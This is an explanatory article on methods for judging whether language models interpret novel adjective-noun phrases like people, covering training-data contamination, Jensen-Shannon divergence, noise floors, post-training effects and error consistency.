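A search for exact words also misses texts with the same content in a different form. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such near-duplicates in all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, and in a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data. They counted a passage as a near-duplicate if it posed the same problem as a benchmark item, or a more general one. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one near-duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They then tested the filters that AI developers use to remove test items from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 per cent of the near-duplicates.

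Training on near-duplicates of some questions can also improve a model's answers to others. Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. Training on passages that merely resembled MuSR problems made almost no difference. A more realistic test on three models used only four near-duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the other half still ended 10 to 11 percentage points higher than without them, although for Olmo 3 part of this gap arose because the model trained without near-duplicates got worse. Near-duplicates of logic puzzles barely helped, and one kind did harm.

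A corpus might never mention a counterfeit scarf but contain many discussions of whether fake handbags are handbags. A model trained on it could not have memorized an answer about the scarf, but its training would have included very similar questions.

An English search of the training data can miss a text that appears there only in translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models trained on Arabic versions of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark got better at the English originals. Developers now also translate training data on a large scale. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a trillion-token collection in 36 languages, developers checked the English documents for benchmark questions before translating them. But they matched sequences of 8 to 13 tokens, which are too long to catch a two-word phrase.

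### Published items and later training

Ross and colleagues had not published their ratings when the companies trained the models in the model study, so those models could not have learned people's answers from them. Newer models could have, because the data are on GitHub and the papers discuss examples like the homemade cat at length. If a current model answers as people do about the cat, its training data may have included text about that example.

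Other tests have leaked too. Xu and colleagues found none of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, in two older corpora, but found 10 per cent of them in a web crawl from January 2025. They also traced some leaks to papers and blogs that quote a test question as an example. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports on 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall questions, score them and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

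Even a search of the whole pretraining corpus misses inputs that the model saw in post-training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error, which outsiders could discover only because the data were public.

With closed models, researchers must rely on weaker evidence. They can use material published after a model's reported cutoff date, when its training data end, but they cannot verify that date, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes. They can also search the public web for the inputs. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares web searches with tests of what models have memorised and concludes that searches alone seriously underestimate contamination.

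Memory tests can mislead too. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, by showing it four versions of a text and asking which had appeared word for word in a public dataset. The model gave the original the highest probability for 47.2 per cent of texts from the dataset, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance, and did so equally often for texts that had never been published. Something other than memory, perhaps more natural wording, must have made the originals easier to pick out.

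### Phrases that are missing for a reason

Many phrases are absent from a corpus because they make no sense. In *Language use is only sparsely compositional*, Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky (2024) studied about 10,000 adjective-noun pairs that did not appear in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has some 385 million words. They asked 1,000 people to each rate 200 pairs from 1 to 7 for how much sense they made. Most pairs got low ratings. *Yellow certainty* and *married weapon* averaged 1, but *lucky grandmother* and *amazing emperor* averaged 7.

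A researcher who chose phrases only because they were absent from a corpus would end up with mostly nonsense, and might mistake a model's trouble with nonsense for trouble with novelty. Ross and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing senseless combinations before collecting ratings.

Sathe and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the probability that language models gave to the noun after the adjective. The models ranged from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to MPT-30B, with 30 billion. Each model's probabilities accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how people ranked the pairs (R² below 0.1). People agreed closely with one another, so noisy ratings cannot explain the weak match.

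But the result is weak evidence about how models handle new phrases. All of these models are far less capable than current ones. The probability of a noun also reflects how often people talk about something, so *lucky grandmother* can make sense and still be unlikely to be written. The researchers accept that the models might contain information about whether a phrase makes sense that these probabilities do not reveal. "Unattested" here means absent from a corpus several hundred times smaller than C4, so many of the sensible pairs probably appeared in the models' training data.

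### What equal performance rules out

If a model answers by recalling each item, it should do worse on phrases that were not in its training data. Ross and colleagues tested this in the model study. In the experiment where a short setting determined the answer, every model except Llama 2 70B Chat did about as well on zero-frequency bigrams as on frequent ones, but that comparison included only six zero-frequency bigrams, with two settings each. The full set of 798 bigrams provides better evidence. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, they found no effect of frequency on the gap between the model's answers and people's, after controlling for the type of adjective and the average and spread of the human ratings.

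This counts against memorisation of the item, even if C4 is an imperfect stand-in for the real training data. Some of the 180 bigrams may have occurred a few times in that data, but they must still have been much rarer than phrases like *homemade bread*. If the model were answering mainly by recall, such a large difference in exposure should have affected its answers.

One weakness of the comparison is that a phrase can be common even if its answer is not. People often write about homemade bread but rarely say that it is bread. The models may therefore have had few answers to memorise even for the frequent phrases, in which case we should expect equal performance. Having so few answers to memorise would be a further reason to doubt memorisation, but it would also make the comparison a less demanding test than it seems. A model could also perform equally well by recalling some of the frequent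 answers and working out the rest.

Equal performance does not distinguish analogy from composition, because both can work on a phrase that was not in the training data. To rule out analogy solely because a phrase was absent from that data, researchers would have to show that similar phrases, such as *counterfeit watch* and *counterfeit handbag*, were absent too, but these phrases almost certainly did appear.

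## Measuring how close a model comes to the spread of human answers

The second premise of the argument is that the model's answer is human-like. Researchers can't check this by counting correct answers when a question has no agreed answer, as with "Is a homemade cat still a cat?" The people who rated this phrase were spread evenly over the four answers from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", so treating any one of these as correct would mark three quarters of the people wrong.

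Accuracy makes more sense when the question includes enough detail to settle the answer. For the model study, Ross and colleagues first used the 28 phrases that come with two short settings each, making 56 questions. In one setting for *fake concert*, a band claims losses on its tax return from a concert that never took place. In the other, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a real band. They counted the model's answer as correct if it was on the intended side of the scale, whether "Probably" or "Definitely".

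People scored 79 per cent, Qwen 2 72B Instruct 80 per cent and Llama 3 70B Instruct 77 per cent. Random guessing would score 40 per cent. "72B" means 72 billion parameters, and "Instruct" or "Chat" means that the developers trained the model to follow instructions after pretraining. The human score measures how well the settings determined the answer, not how well people understand English.

Even here, the score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Llama 2 70B, without the further training, scored 32 per cent under a rule that always counted "Unsure" as wrong, because it often gave that answer. The same answers scored 82 per cent under a more lenient rule that accepts "Unsure" when it is close enough to the human average.

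### One rating against the human average

Ross and colleagues also used the lenient rule for all 798 phrases without a setting. They numbered the answers from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes") and took the model's most probable answer as its rating. The rating passed if it fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, after rounding to whole ratings. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary.

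The rule is easiest to pass where people disagree most. If 11 of 12 people rate a phrase 5 and the other rates it 4, the mean is 4.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.3, so only a 5 passes. If six people rate it 1 and six rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2, so every rating from 1 to 5 passes, including 3 ("Unsure"), which nobody chose.

The "majority" baseline answers "Definitely yes" for the six typically subsective adjectives and "Unsure" for the six typically privative ones. It ignores the noun, so it gives the same answer for a counterfeit scarf and a counterfeit dollar bill. It still passed on 88.5 per cent of the phrases, compared with 46 per cent for random guessing.

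Llama 3 70B Instruct passed on 89.2 per cent, barely above the majority baseline. The paper's main text describes it as the only model to beat that baseline, but the full results in the appendix show that two others did too. Llama 3 70B without instruction training passed on 89.1 per cent, and Qwen 2 72B Instruct passed on 94.4 per cent, slightly more than the 93.3 per cent for people.

Ross and colleagues recognise that this measure is too lenient to show whether a model is human-like. They still suggest that the larger models must be doing more than simple analogy, because those models scored far above a basic analogy program. But the majority baseline, which doesn't use the noun, beat that program by almost as much, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the models work.

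### A distance between two distributions

A stricter test compares all five of the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. Ross and colleagues did this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the human distribution and Q the model's, and let M be their average, so that Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2 for each answer i. The divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ),

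where terms with a probability of zero count as zero. Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Using it to compare P and Q directly can give an infinite result if one of them gives an answer no probability. Comparing each with their average avoids this and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose 25 per cent of people answer "Probably yes" and 75 per cent answer "Definitely yes", while the model assigns "Definitely yes" a probability of 1. Then P = (0.25, 0.75), Q = (0, 1) and M = (0.125, 0.875).

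- The human sum is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.875) = 0.250 − 0.167 = 0.083.
- The model's sum is 1 × log₂(1/0.875) = 0.193.
- The divergence is half of 0.083 + 0.193, or about 0.14.

The documentation for the software library dit, *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, explains the measure with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, and the divergence is how much information the colour provides about which urn the ball came from. To compare a model with people, one urn would contain people's answers and the other the model's. A divergence of 0 means that an answer provides no information about its source, and 1 means that the source can always be identified from the answer.

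Some programs return the square root of the divergence, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance. For the example above, the function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, would return a distance of 0.37 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.31 with its default natural logarithms. A user on GitHub reported that the philentropy package labelled its result a distance but returned the divergence. Anyone comparing scores from two papers therefore needs to know which quantity each paper reports and which logarithm it uses.

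The measure also does not depend on the order of the answers. If everyone said "Probably yes" and the model was certain of "Definitely yes", the divergence would be 1, the same as if everyone had said "Definitely not". The earth mover's distance, which measures how far along the scale the probability would have to move, would be much smaller in the first case.

### How the models scored

Ross and colleagues computed the divergence for each phrase and averaged the results to get a score, where lower is better. They also scored a uniform baseline, which gives each of the five answers a probability of 20 per cent.

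| | All phrases | Typically privative adjectives | Typically subsective adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
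| Majority baseline | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The majority baseline, which did well on the lenient measure, has the worst overall score on this one. For privative adjectives it always answers "Unsure", which is near the middle of people's answers but nothing like their spread. Only Llama 3 70B Instruct and Qwen 2 72B Instruct scored better than the baseline on subsective adjectives, where most people say "Definitely yes".

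Llama 3 70B Instruct has the best overall score, but on the privative adjectives it scores 0.26, which is worse than the 0.20 of the strongest baseline, spreading probability evenly over all five answers. Qwen and Mixtral did worse still. Llama answered "Definitely yes" too often, and neither it nor Qwen used "Unsure" as people do. Llama's overall score is therefore the best mainly because of the phrases where always answering "Definitely yes" also does well. An average also does not measure error consistency, which is whether two systems succeed and fail on the same items.

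Ross and colleagues also counted how many phrases a model fits reasonably well, which they defined as a divergence below 0.25. Llama 3 70B Instruct met this standard on 75.3 per cent of the 798 phrases.

The cut-off is fairly generous, since a model could pass while giving no probability to answers that 42 per cent of people chose. If a model is certain of one answer, the divergence depends only on how many people chose something else. With five out of 12, it is 0.248 and the phrase still counts as human-like, but with six it rises to 0.31 and the phrase no longer counts.

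### Asking the model for twelve stories

People's answers vary partly because they picture different things. Ross and colleagues tried to reproduce this variation by having Llama 3 70B Instruct write 12 stories of 50 to 100 words about each phrase. They then asked the model the question again for each story, which gave 12 ratings per phrase, about as many as people had given.

Some of the stories varied in the intended way. In one story about a fake crowd, a video game company hires people in costumes to queue outside a shop, and the model rated them as definitely a crowd. In another, the organisers of a Christmas market set out mannequins in winter coats, and the model answered "Probably not". Writing the stories took about 400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), so the researchers tried this with only one model.

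On average, the stories made the fit worse. The divergence rose from 0.17 to 0.24, and the share of phrases below the cut-off fell from 75.3 to 61.4 per cent. Among the phrases with privative adjectives that only one method fitted well, the stories fitted 45 and the direct probabilities fitted 187. *Fake leg* was one of the 45, because many of its stories were about prosthetic legs that the model rated as legs.

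The two methods gave very different results for *homemade cat*. When asked directly, the model put essentially all its probability on "Definitely yes", the one answer nobody had given. The model's distribution did not overlap with the human one, so the divergence was 1.00. When the model wrote stories, many were about knitted or cardboard cats. In one, a boy and his mother sew a cat from old T-shirts, and the model judged that it was probably not a cat. With the stories, the divergence fell to 0.33. A model that split its ratings evenly between two of the four answers people used would score about the same (0.31).

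The model could therefore describe the kind of homemade cat that people have in mind and judge it much as they do, but it did not do so when asked the direct question. Someone who saw only the score of 1.00 might conclude that the model lacked this ability.

The stories also failed in ways that have little to do with how the model judges phrases. Most stories for *useful heart* were about metaphorical hearts, such as the heart of a community, and those for *false market* were about physical markets, not economic ones. For *fake concert*, the model repeated nearly the same plot 12 times. It also never answered "Unsure". Ross and colleagues suggest explicitly asking for stories that would lead to different answers, which might improve the fit.

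### How much divergence is due to chance

Even a perfect model would score above 0 on these phrases, because about 12 people rated each one and another 12 would have answered somewhat differently. The noise floor is the divergence expected from chance alone. In the analogy study, Ross and colleagues estimated it by drawing new sets of ratings at random from the human distributions. They report an average divergence of 0.05 in the text, but 0.04 overall and 0.05 for the privative adjectives in the results table. Repeating the experiment with new raters might give a somewhat higher figure, because redrawing can't produce an answer that none of the original raters chose.

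Llama 3 70B Instruct's score of 0.08 on subsective adjectives is therefore not far from the best score we could expect. Its score of 0.26 on privative adjectives is about five times the noise floor, so chance cannot explain most of that gap.

The noise floor depends strongly on the number of raters. Suppose a population is evenly split between two answers, a model gives each a probability of 0.5, and a researcher asks only one person. The human distribution in the data is then (1, 0), while the model's is (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), and the divergence is ½ × 0.415 + ½ × 0.208, or about 0.31. The model matches the population exactly but fails the 0.25 cut-off, whichever answer the person gives.

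With more raters, the expected divergence for this perfect model falls quickly:

| Number of raters | Expected divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.02 |

The expected divergence also depends on how people disagree. With 12 raters, it is about 0.08 if the population is spread evenly over all five answers instead of two. If everyone agrees, it is zero. A perfect model would therefore appear to do worse on phrases that divide people over many answers.

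This affects Ross and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 70B Instruct's divergence rises with the standard deviation of the human ratings, by about 0.14 for each point on the scale. An even spread over all five answers has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the predicted rise from full agreement to an even spread is about 0.20. Chance alone could produce 0.08 of that. The model probably has more trouble with divisive phrases, but less than the raw figures suggest.

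Small samples also put the story method at a disadvantage. The direct method uses the model's exact probabilities, so chance affects only the human ratings. The story method compares 12 human ratings with 12 model ratings, which roughly doubles the divergence expected when there is no real difference. Some of the gap between 0.24 and 0.17 may therefore be due to the small number of stories.

### Should a model's probabilities match people's disagreement?

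Even with thousands of raters, it would be unclear what a mismatch between a model's probabilities and the frequencies of human answers means. Ross and colleagues themselves doubt that the two ought to match.

The human distribution shows how answers vary across people, while the model's distribution shows how much probability it gives each answer. If six people are certain that a fake crowd is a crowd and six are certain that it isn't, the population is evenly divided although nobody in it is unsure. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 matches the population but no individual in it. A model that gives one answer a probability of 1 matches half of the people, but its divergence from the population is 0.31.

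Whether the match matters depends on how a researcher interprets the model's probabilities. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by many writers, so a researcher can reasonably read its probabilities as a forecast of what the next person would say. In that case, they should match the population. Developers then train the model further to respond as a single assistant, and its probabilities may come closer to reflecting one respondent's confidence. There is no obvious reason for that confidence to match the disagreement among 12 people.

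A match can also improve without any change in what the model has learned about scarves or cats. A setting called temperature makes a model's probabilities more even or more extreme without changing their order. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The model would then exactly match a population split 75 to 25. Differences in divergence between models may therefore partly reflect how sharply they concentrate their probability rather than how they interpret the phrases.

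The divergence is therefore most useful to someone who wants a model to stand in for a population. Even a poor match is only weak evidence that the model does not compose meanings, because a person who composes the meaning of *homemade cat*, pictures a knitted one and firmly answers "Probably not" would also match the population badly.

### Post-training makes models less human-like

Post-training turns a base model, the product of pretraining, into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of post-training in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments that contains almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. In one experiment, people see strings such as *seaplane* and *bunkpunk* and press a key to say whether each is an English word.

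The researchers gave each model the transcript of a person's session and recorded the probability the model assigned to each response the person made. Using data set aside for testing, they compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every direct comparison. The average effect size (the difference in fit divided by its standard deviation across responses or experiments) was 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason step by step and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are consistent, but all are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered small. They were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language.

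One possible explanation is that post-training works like a lower temperature, putting too much probability on the answer the base model already ranks highest. Post-trained models' top answers would then match people's choices as often as base models' do. Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation.

The model study includes five such pairs. Its results allow a comparison on the adjective-noun phrases, though Ross and colleagues did not design it to isolate the effect of post-training. Each cell gives the divergence for the base model, then for the post-trained one.

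| Model | All phrases | Typically privative adjectives | Typically subsective adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.25 | 0.43 → 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.46 |

Post-training worsened the fit for privative adjectives in four pairs and improved it in none. For subsective adjectives, it improved the fit for three of the five models, and by a large amount for Llama 3 70B. This suggests that post-training makes a model better at matching people where they mostly agree on "Definitely yes" and worse where they disagree, which would explain why the overall scores changed so little.

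In the experiment with settings, base Llama 3 70B was right in 93 per cent of the settings that called for a no and 75 per cent of those that called for a yes. For the Instruct version, the figures were 61 and 93 per cent. Ross and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have made the model more likely to answer yes. The smaller Llama 3 model changed in the same direction, but the Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

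The effect of post-training also depends on the task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. They excluded pairs in which neither model predicted people well or either model put too little probability on the available choices. In the remaining comparisons, the base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 cases, and the post-trained model's in 22.

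The result reversed when the decisions had no history. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 on single-round games, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves models towards how people ought to behave according to standard theory. That helps when people behave that way, but not when they retaliate or respond to a partner's reputation. If post-training had simply damaged the models' knowledge of people, they should have done worse on both kinds of task.

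The scarf question has no history either, but it also lacks a standard theory of the right answer, so it is unclear which result should carry over. The language experiments in Psych-201 are a closer comparison, and in those, post-training made models match human answers less well.

### Why preferred answers differ from typical ones

Part of post-training usually consists of making the answers that people prefer more probable. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show mathematically why this can make a model less like the people whose preferences it learns. In the standard version of the method, the ideal result is

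new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is a score for how much people like the answer and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If the model begins with exactly the human distribution, it keeps that distribution only if people like all the answers equally.

Suppose people are evenly split between "Unsure" and "Probably yes", but prefer an assistant that commits to an answer. If exp(r/β) is three times as large for "Probably yes" as for "Unsure", the trained model gives "Probably yes" 75 per cent of the time. Its answers then reflect what people want to hear from an assistant rather than what they say themselves. This may be one reason Llama 3 70B Instruct and Qwen 2 72B Instruct use "Unsure" so differently from people, although nobody has tested that explanation on these phrases.

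Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange. In some versions they weighted all answers to a question equally, and in others they gave more weight to either popular or unpopular answers. The models predicted new human answers less well with either kind of unequal weighting than with equal weighting. They also did worse than with equal weighting in all 40 runs where the researchers assigned the same unequal weights at random. People wrote all the text, so exposure to machine-written text cannot explain the result.

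However, the effect of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a common method, depends on the starting model. It moved models already fitted to human answers away from those answers in all four combinations of model and website, but it moved the answers generated by ordinary post-trained models closer to people's in three of the four, probably because it also exposed those models to human writing.

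Further training can also make models more human-like if it is designed to. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, the model trained on millions of human decisions, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks, with an average effect size of 0.28. Yuan and colleagues trained their models directly on human answers, which made the models' answers harder to tell from people's. A closer fit is useful for simulating people, but it provides little evidence about how the models produce their answers.

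### What about current models?

The scores on the 798 phrases all come from models released by 2024. No published study appears to test newer models on these phrases, and the 2025 analogy study still relies on the results for Llama 3 70B Instruct. Ross and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 because their method needs the probability of every answer.

More capable models do not necessarily match the spread of human answers more closely. Binz and colleagues found that newer Qwen base models predict people better than older ones, but the gap between base and post-trained models has widened. The average effect size for instruction tuning was 0.02 for Qwen2 (the generation in the model study), 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3, and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. A new test on the adjective-noun phrases should therefore include the base and post-trained versions of each model. It should also report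 the privative adjectives separately.

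## Comparing agreement item by item

A model's answers can match people's on average even if it disagrees with them about every phrase. Suppose everyone says that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf and that a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, and a model gives the opposite answer to both questions. The model and the people would each answer yes half the time.

| | People who say yes | Model's probability of yes | Divergence |
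|---|---|---|---|
| counterfeit scarf | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| counterfeit dollar bill | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| both phrases pooled | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Pooling the answers before comparing them gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0, a perfect match, even though comparing them phrase by phrase gives 1, the worst possible score, for both phrases. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in the model study by computing the divergence for each phrase and then averaging. But the average doesn't show how the divergence varies between phrases. Llama 3 70B Instruct's average of 0.17 could come from a moderate mismatch on every phrase, or from a perfect match on 83 per cent of the phrases and no overlap on the rest.

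### A high correlation from two easy classes

Researchers often summarise item-level agreement with a correlation. It is 1 if the model's ratings rise exactly in step with people's, 0 if there is no such trend, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Here are some invented mean ratings on the five-point scale:

| Phrase | Type of adjective | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | typically privative | 1.5 | 2.5 |
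| B | typically privative | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | typically privative | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| D | typically subsective | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| E | typically subsective | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| F | typically subsective | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and people's is 0.81 across all six phrases, but −1 within each class, where the model ranks the phrases in exactly the reverse of people's order. The overall correlation is high only because the model gives higher ratings to phrases with subsective adjectives. The majority baseline in the model study does that too, and it ignores the noun. Its ratings would also correlate with people's across the whole set, but it gives every phrase in a class the same rating, so its correlation within either class would be undefined.

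A much milder version of this happens in real data. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events, such as what happens to a glass when someone bumps the table. The problems fell into 11 categories, each in two formats. For Gemma 4 12B, the model that fitted people best, the averages for these 22 groups correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89, but the correlations within the groups were only moderate.

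The researchers then wrote sets of problems that differed only in a detail that should not matter. In one problem, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The correct answer is that the coffee gets colder, and 79 per cent of people chose it. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent answered correctly. Across these problems, Gemma's correlation with people was 0.40. This is still a real resemblance, and it is more interesting than the 0.89 because a model can't achieve it just by making more errors in the same categories as people.

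### Getting the same items wrong

When questions have right answers, researchers can check whether two systems get the same ones wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure of this, called error consistency, to compare people with image classifiers. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), an older measure of agreement between human raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

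Let p₁ and p₂ be the two systems' accuracies. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The agreement expected by chance is therefore

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If O is the agreement actually observed, then

κ = (O − E)/(1 − E).

A κ of 0 means two systems agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they make errors on exactly the same items. If two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they should agree by chance on 68 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

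| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Only one right | 32 | 10 |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |
| κ | 0 | 0.69 |

An agreement of 90 per cent would mean much less if both systems were 95 per cent accurate. Chance alone would then produce 90.5 per cent agreement, and κ would be slightly negative.

Most of the adjective-noun questions have no right answer, so error consistency could apply only to the 56 questions in the model study that come with a setting. For the others, a researcher can compute Cohen's kappa (κ) on the answers themselves. The correction for chance matters there too. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same texts and agreed very often on one category, mainly because they nearly always answered "False". Over all comparisons, κ averaged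 only 0.118.

### People and image classifiers

In one of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, each image combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, so they tended to find the same images hard. People and ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a κ of 0.068.

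The team also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Its makers had called it the best current model of the part of that system that recognises objects. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people, no better than ResNet-50's, and a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that many such comparisons are less certain than they look. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing a new set of items at random from the original ones and recalculating κ. Even with 400 items, the 95 per cent interval for κ can span about 0.2. When they reanalysed a benchmark of 52 networks, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than the networks were with people, but many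 of the differences between networks could have been due to chance. They recommend an accuracy of around 75 per cent and at least 1,000 items, far more than the 56 questions.

They also interpret κ in terms of copying. If two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. The κ of 0.69 above would correspond to copying 69 per cent of the answers.

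This interpretation fails when accuracies differ, because the difference limits κ. Suppose people are right on 70 per cent of items and a model on 95 per cent. If the model's errors are as human-like as possible, they all fall on items that people also miss. The two then agree on 75 per cent of items, made up of the 70 per cent that people get right and the 5 per cent that both get wrong. Chance would produce 68 per cent agreement, so κ cannot exceed 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. A model that makes no errors always has a κ of 0.

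### More accurate but less human-like

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) reported on 45 models that identified objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the average error consistency between people (κ = 0.489). The models' rankings by accuracy and by consistency with people correlated at only 0.38. SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and Claude Opus 4.6 were both more accurate than people. SigLIP shared relatively little of people's error pattern, while Claude's errors were about as consistent with people's as people's are with each other.

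The researchers argue that accuracy does not constrain κ, but this conflicts with the limit Klein and colleagues describe. People averaged 72 per cent on the silhouettes, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy could reach a κ of at most 0.44, below the human figure, even if it failed only on silhouettes that everybody failed on. This may be why some of the 30 more accurate models fell short of the human level. The limit does not explain why models with similar accuracy differed so much in consistency, which is the stronger part of the result. But there were only 80 silhouettes, so the estimates for individual models are rough.

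An earlier comparison using distorted photographs, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), had a similar outcome. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, but error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4.

These results are all about vision. Thirty of Athreya and Malladi's 45 models were language models that also accept images, but how a model names silhouettes is little evidence of how it interprets *counterfeit scarf*.

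### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have since adapted error consistency to language models, mainly to compare models with one another. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas the original counts them as agreement because both are wrong.

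*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

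The 33 per cent figure assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of the three wrong answers attracts 70 per cent of errors and the others 15 per cent each, two systems that err independently will choose the same one about 54 per cent of the time. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions.

Comparisons with people show less overlap. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that, on most of its datasets, the questions that are hard for language models have little relation to those that people consider hard. Models are also poor at predicting which questions students will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty ratings correlated with the actual difficulties at 0.34, and the older GPT-4.1's at 0.44. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

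Studdiford and Lupyan also found that more accurate models can match people less closely. People solved 71 per cent of the everyday problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 solved 87 per cent, but both models matched people's answers less closely than Gemma 4 12B, which solved 61 per cent. As with the silhouettes, a model that makes few errors has fewer chances to make the same errors as people.

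### Similar errors from different strategies

Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. They illustrate why similar errors are not sufficient with two standard methods of sorting a list. Quicksort repeatedly divides the list into larger and smaller elements, while Mergesort sorts short stretches and combines them, yet both always produce the same result.

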